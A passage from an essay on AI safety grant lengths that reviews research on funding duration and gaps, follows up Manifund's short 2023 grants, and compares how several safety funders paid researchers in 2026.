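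The study followed 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on the NIH. Removing people with no close counterpart in the other group left 69 Hughes investigators and 348 prize winners. The study gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes scientists, and compared how each group's output changed. By the authors' preferred estimates, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. Hughes scientists also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they took more risks.

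The Hughes scientists' output rose above the prize winners' only four to five years after appointment, so a funder who checked after two years would have seen no benefit. The Hughes scientists also changed topics more than the prize winners did. Long funding therefore need not tie people to a project if the funder lets them change topics.

These results support Carey's view that secure people can do excellent work, but they don't isolate the effect of grant length. Hughes investigators also had more money, better feedback and more freedom, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The institute might also have been good at spotting people who were about to do something original. It chose scientists with outstanding records, so the study provides little evidence about what a long grant would do for a beginner. Hughes also didn't offer unconditional security,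 since it dropped about 15% of investigators at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effects of a grant's length from those of its size by asking 4,175 American professors about hypothetical grants. Each professor saw a grant of random size and length, between $100,000 and $2 million and between two and ten years, and picked the two most important changes it would allow in their research. Longer grants made professors care less about speed, but made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. All the effects were small. Lengthening or enlarging a grant by 15–30% shifted the chance that a professor would pick a given change by one or two percentage points.

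The professors also said they would give up, on average, about $57,000 of funding for an extra year, or 7% of a typical grant in the experiment. This is only weak evidence against Carey's case for longer grants, because the professors were mostly choosing how long they had to spend a research budget. Grants covered only about $25,000 of their average salary of about $157,000. An independent researcher's grant is often their whole income, so spreading the same sum over twice the time would halve their pay. Carey was asking for another year's money along with the extra year.

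The result on risk is a bigger problem for supporters of longer grants, because independent researchers have no tenure. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors may face job reviews so soon that a slightly longer grant makes no difference. If so, a researcher whose grants go from six months to twelve may still avoid risky work because the next renewal is less than a year away.

The study that best matches an independent researcher's position is about interrupted funding. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax and employment records to follow people working in university labs. They looked only at large NIH grants that the agency renewed, so failure to win a renewal can't explain any differences between the labs. They compared labs where the new money came more than 30 days late with labs that had no such gap. More than a fifth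 of the renewed grants had a gap of this length.

In labs that depended on one such grant, an interruption raised the chance that a person no longer had work in the United States by three percentage points, or almost 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. It was twice as large for graduate students and recent PhDs, while professors' employment hardly changed. Among those who stayed in work, people from interrupted labs earned 20% less than the others. Interruptions had no effect in labs with several grants. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, so even a month or two without money seems to have made people leave.

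An independent researcher with one grant is in much the same position as a junior member of a single-grant lab. They may be less vulnerable if they can return to a software job, and they can at least speak to the funder themselves. But the harm that Tham and colleagues measured comes from a gap in funding, which could follow a grant of any length. Funders could prevent much of it by deciding earlier or tapering payments, without moving to multi-year grants. Longer grants would also help, because funding would have fewer chances to lapse.

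The research offers little direct guidance on the choice between six months and twelve. The shortest grant in the survey lasted two years, and the biologists' results took longer than that to appear. Laboratory biology is probably slower than many AI experiments, though perhaps no slower than building a new theory of alignment. Myers and Tham thought a real experiment with academic grants would cost too much, since the median grant at the universities they studied was $300,000 over three years. An experiment in AI safety would be cheaper. A funder that made a hundred six-month grants of $40,000 could choose fifty at random and double their length for $2 million, minus what it would have spent on renewing those grants anyway.

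## What short grants led to, and how funders pay in 2026

No AI safety funder seems to have run such an experiment, but some grants from 2023 are now old enough to follow up. Manifund has given regrantors budgets for AI safety every year since then. In a 2026 appeal for donations, it described how a few of the early grants turned out, including three that paid for six months or less.

### Three grants from 2023

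The shortest grant went to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker paid him $7,200 for five weeks. Long had ideas for experiments that needed little more than a desk and access to an AI company's models. He had good contacts at the leading companies but was unsure whether to ask them. Becker found it "preposterous" that one of the world's top experts on the subject should hesitate. The grant let Long spend the five weeks on research instead of job applications.

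A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Eleos ran the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a leading AI model, Claude Opus 4. These evaluations look for signs that a model has interests that people ought to consider. Long wrote in his final report that the grant was "absolutely clutch".

Long was paid at an ordinary rate, about $75,000 a year, and five weeks cost very little. But he must have had other support for most of the year before Eleos. A grant this short also needs a quick decision. Applicants to the LTFF waited two months on average in 2023, so Long could easily have waited longer for the money than the five weeks it paid for.

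Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months, apparently funded by the LTFF, when he received a Manifund grant in July 2023. The regrantor Marcus Abramovitch started the grant, which Manifund lists as $25,000 for another six months. A private donor, Dylan Mavrides, gave $25,000 to bring the project up to its minimum funding. Bloom's pay stayed the same as under the LTFF if this was in addition to Abramovitch's money, but halved if it was the same $25,000.

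Bloom had proposed work on trajectory models and agent simulators. He used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, and to work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a related project. Like Logan Smith, he ended up doing something more useful than he had first proposed. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, although the LTFF's evaluator had doubted in 2023 that any safety organisation would hire him.

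Bloom's case could be used to argue for either short or long grants. Abramovitch backed him after only six months of independent work, so a short trial gave one funder enough evidence to decide. But SAE Lens came out of the second six months, and Bloom needed the money for that period just as the LTFF was putting grants on hold. Without Abramovitch's support, he might have gone back to an ordinary job instead of building it.

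The third grant began as a six-month project proposed by Jesse Hoogland and colleagues. By the end of it, they expected to know whether "developmental interpretability" was a workable line of research. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, especially at sudden changes called phase transitions. Rachel Weinberg was excited about the idea and offered to add 10% to other regrantors' contributions. Evan Hubinger took up the offer, and the two of them, with Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, eventually gave $143,000.

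That grant was the first funding for Timaeus, a research organisation that later merged with another called Resolution. The merged organisation received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Six months suited Hoogland's project because the question had a natural end point, after which the regrantors could decide whether to continue funding it. But the $143,000 went to a team starting an organisation, so the result is weak evidence of how a lone researcher on a stipend would cope with a grant of the same length.

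### Successes chosen afterwards

Manifund was raising money when it picked these examples. Its writer asked an AI assistant, Claude Cowork, to rank all the grants in retrospect, then described the top five and the eighth. Those six grants total about $740,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting.

Looking only at successes can be fair when judging whether the whole programme was worthwhile. Manifund calculated that its $143,000 for Timaeus would now be worth $7.6 million if treated like an early investment in a company. By that calculation, this one grant covered the cost of all the others. The figure mostly reflects how much a later funder was willing to pay, which is some indirect evidence of good research.

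We can't tell from the successes alone how long the grants should have been. We don't know how Long, Bloom or Hoogland would have done with a year's funding. Long might have founded Eleos sooner, or Bloom might have felt less pressure to do something useful and spent the year on his original topic. Manifund's account also leaves out the researchers whose funding stopped. In the summer of 2023, its regrantors also gave two people $60,000 for six months to write a paper on how to define disempowerment. That project isn't among the listed successes, though it may have gone well.

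Manifund publishes a list of all its regrants, so someone could find out what happened to every individual it funded in 2023. If most of those on short grants were still doing safety research three years later, fears that short grants end careers early would look exaggerated. Simply comparing them with people on longer grants would still be misleading, because regrantors probably give longer grants to people they already trust.

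Regrantors' budgets may also affect how long their grants last. For 2026, Manifund proposed starting 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each. An $80,000 stipend for a year would use most of that on one person, while six months at the same rate would leave $60,000 for others. Regrantors can earn a larger budget by making exciting grants, and several can share the cost of one project. Even so, a regrantor with a small budget and many promising applicants has a strong reason to offer six months.

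### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. According to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The average grant was about $42,000, the same as six months' pay for the software engineer in the earlier example, though some of the money went to organisations.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the decision but said other managers might disagree with parts of his reasoning. When the LTFF began, few other funders made grants in AI safety. By 2026 several had large programmes for technical research and career changes, and the LTFF's managers felt they could do more good elsewhere. Small grants also need staff who can focus on them, but the LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time on other work.

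Parikh also mentioned legal trouble. Many of the grants he was most excited about were unusual, including some to individuals, and created extra work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity handling them. He adjusted which grants he would consider to fit what the charity could manage. If much of that work comes with every new grant, a one-year grant is easier for the charity than two six-month grants.

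The managers also gave up the fund's name, because Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. When the fund closed, the trust that researchers had built with those people became somewhat less useful to them. In 2023 a commenter wanted an ongoing relationship with one grantmaker instead of multi-year grants, but such a relationship ends when the grantmaker moves on.

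The break was only partial. Parikh became an adviser to the replacement fund, and he and Oliver Habryka agreed to evaluate applications for a second new funder, Lightcone Commons. With applicants' permission, the LTFF passed almost all its open applications to Lightcone Commons. It planned to send about a quarter of its remaining money to the replacement fund and distribute most of the rest through Lightcone Commons, with LTFF managers directing that money.

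### The Transformative AI Fund

The replacement is the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin runs full time. Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, and individuals can apply at any time, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. The fund does not publish a standard grant length. At $7,000 a month, the rate the LTFF's 70% rule gave for that engineer, a typical grant would last between six weeks and 21 months.

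Lundin's team has good reason to answer quickly. EA Funds notes that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safe job, since they "need to eat and keep the lights on". But after the LTFF failed to keep its eight-week promise, the team declined to publish a target response time until it could meet one, and warned that replies would be slower at first. Someone applying for a renewal in late 2026 therefore had little basis for deciding how early to apply.

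The fund promised its first quarterly report, with figures on response times, before the end of 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. The fund also plans to break grants down by subject and size and to assess their impact. Adding the length of each grant and the share of grantees who win a renewal would take little work, and that share could replace the invented 80% renewal rate used earlier.

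Individuals are eligible, but the fund's main concern is a shortage of organisations. EA Funds expects a lot of money from people who have grown rich from AI, and cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended charitable spending. If money becomes plentiful, funders will care less than they did in 2023 about saving $40,000 by ending a grant early. But researchers may receive the money mainly through jobs at new organisations, which is what Adam Gleave preferred in 2020.

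### Lightcone Commons

Habryka designed Lightcone Commons as a platform that several donors share. Evaluators rank applications, each donor decides which evaluators to follow, and donors who want to support the same project split the cost. Individuals can apply. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million and planned further rounds about every three months.

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, with decisions due around 23 October and payment within another month. Anyone who applied a day late could expect an answer around 23 January and might not have the money until late February, a wait as long as a six-month grant.

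When a commenter complained that people would wait two to five months, Habryka replied that the early closing date applied only to the first round. He expected later waits to average about two months, and hoped to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks. Even then, payment could take up to another month, so a researcher would have to allow nearly two months between applying and being paid.

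Lightcone Commons can also pay people between rounds. A donor can give a trusted person, called a direct grantor, a budget to spend immediately without anyone else's agreement. Suppose a direct grantor gives a researcher $10,000 in November. If the next round awards the researcher $40,000, $10,000 of that repays the direct grantor's budget and the researcher receives the other $30,000. If the round awards nothing, the budget isn't repaid.

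This solves the main problem with the bridge loans that people discussed in 2023, because a rejected researcher has nothing to repay. Habryka wanted most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks, but said direct grants would be limited in the first round. How well the system works will depend on whether direct grantors will risk their budgets on newcomers.

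Renewals may take less effort too. Applicants can keep editing an application after submitting it, so a researcher could add six months of results to the same document instead of starting again. Evaluators can read comments that others chose to share in earlier rounds.

Lightcone Commons can't guarantee funding for future years because its donors may leave at any time. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round only if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz tied his support for the rest of the year to how the first round went. A researcher on a one-year grant may face a different group of donors when the grant ends.

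The platform has since settled its first round and published a report on it, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that donors decide whether to make their grants public. A public list may therefore leave some out, and it wouldn't show how many independent researchers asked for a renewal and didn't get one.

### Following the work and paying for it

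The LTFF required a progress report but mostly judged a grantee's work when they applied again. Some other funders monitor grantees more closely, and others hardly at all.

grantmaking.ai, a platform that ran a $1 million round in 2026, asks grantees to post a public update every quarter. Manifund, which handles the payments, lists grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and no set length. At $7,000 a month, the maximum would last about seven months, so a researcher with ordinary living costs would probably post two or three updates. Because the updates are public, other funders can read them too, and a researcher who needs a new backer has something to show besides finished papers. The drawback, as with frequent renewals, is that a beginner may choose a project that will look respectable after three months.

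The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports several areas of technology, ties money more directly to progress. Under the late-2025 terms of its *Secure AI Grant*, it funded both short and multi-year projects. It could pay for longer or larger projects in installments, with later payments depending on progress. Grantees sent brief updates on their progress toward agreed milestones.

In 2020, someone asked the LTFF whether its managers wrote down what would justify a renewal. Agreed milestones do this. They give a researcher a definite goal, and the researcher doesn't have to compete with new applicants for the next payment. But they can make it harder to drop a project that no longer looks worthwhile. Under such an arrangement, Bloom might have had to keep working on agent simulators to get his second tranche, unless the funder agreed to change the milestones.

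Foresight Institute's newer call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, typically offers $30,000 to $100,000. The institute favours projects that can produce concrete results in the next one to three years, a longer horizon than most individual grants have had. But it takes about three months to review applications and strongly prefers people who will work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hubs, so few independent researchers elsewhere can count on this funding.

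The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants that other bodies pay. It generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards, though the body that pays may ask for reports. Individuals need a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that agrees to receive the money for them. SFF's main rounds take six to eight months, as long as a typical individual grant lasts. Each round has new evaluators, which gives applicants SFF turned down a fresh chance but means a researcher with a good record may have to explain that record to people who have never seen the work.

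Coefficient Giving runs a separate programme for people changing careers, *Career development and transition funding*, which aims to answer applicants within six weeks and sets no maximum length for grants. Its examples include three, four and six months of study or career exploration, a one-year sabbatical for a professor, and degrees. Cecil Abungu received a grant for a year in AI governance, split between two research institutes, and then another for a PhD. A newcomer can therefore get longer support for a university degree than the programme's examples suggest for independent study.

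Bryce Cai's grant from the same programme was for three to six months. Cai had planned to study several areas of technical AI safety, but then got an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Coefficient Giving let him change his plan, and the internship led to a full-time job. He estimated that the move would have taken several months longer without the grant. The short grant worked well because Cai wanted a way into a job and found a job before he had to look for more funding.

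Coefficient Giving also asks grantees to report any other income they receive while funded, and may then change the grant's amount or period. This leaves more money for other applicants, but makes it harder for grantees to save for the months after a grant, because those who take paid work on the side may lose some of their stipend.

| Funder | Usual amount | Stated grant length | Follow-up during the grant |
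|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–150,000 | None | None stated |
| Lightcone Commons | Varies | None | None stated |
| grantmaking.ai | $5,000–50,000 | None | Public update every quarter |
| Foresight Institute, late 2025 | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Short or multi-year, with no fixed limit | Regular updates, and tranches for some grants |
| SFF | Varies | None | Generally none, but the body that pays may require reports |
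| Coefficient Giving, career funding | Set from the applicant's budget | No maximum | Must report other income |

Most of these funders let applicants choose the length of the grant, so applicants can ask for a year almost everywhere. The exception in practice is grantmaking.ai, where $50,000 would have to cover the whole year. But a newcomer who doesn't know what a funder considers reasonable may ask for six months to be safe. In 2023, Austin Chen proposed monthly grants that continue by default, but none of the six funders publicly offers them.

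### Planning for a crash

For the EA Forum's Funding Strategy Week in late November 2026, Chen contributed *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list of questions he had written in October for a meeting on AI safety strategy. He asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who commented on his draft reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher.

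Chen suspected that AI safety funding was heavily exposed to such a crash. Much of it comes from AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and he thought that Tallinn and Moskovitz also had a lot of their wealth in AI. Having six funders to apply to, instead of mainly the LTFF, protects a researcher against one funder's bad judgement or slow replies, but much less against a crash that hits most of the donors at once, as the collapse of FTX partly did in 2022.

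Another comment on Chen's draft suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That may be true for the field, but researchers would still have rent to pay. Someone paid a full year in advance could use the remaining months to look for work, while someone paid quarterly would have at most three months' money left.
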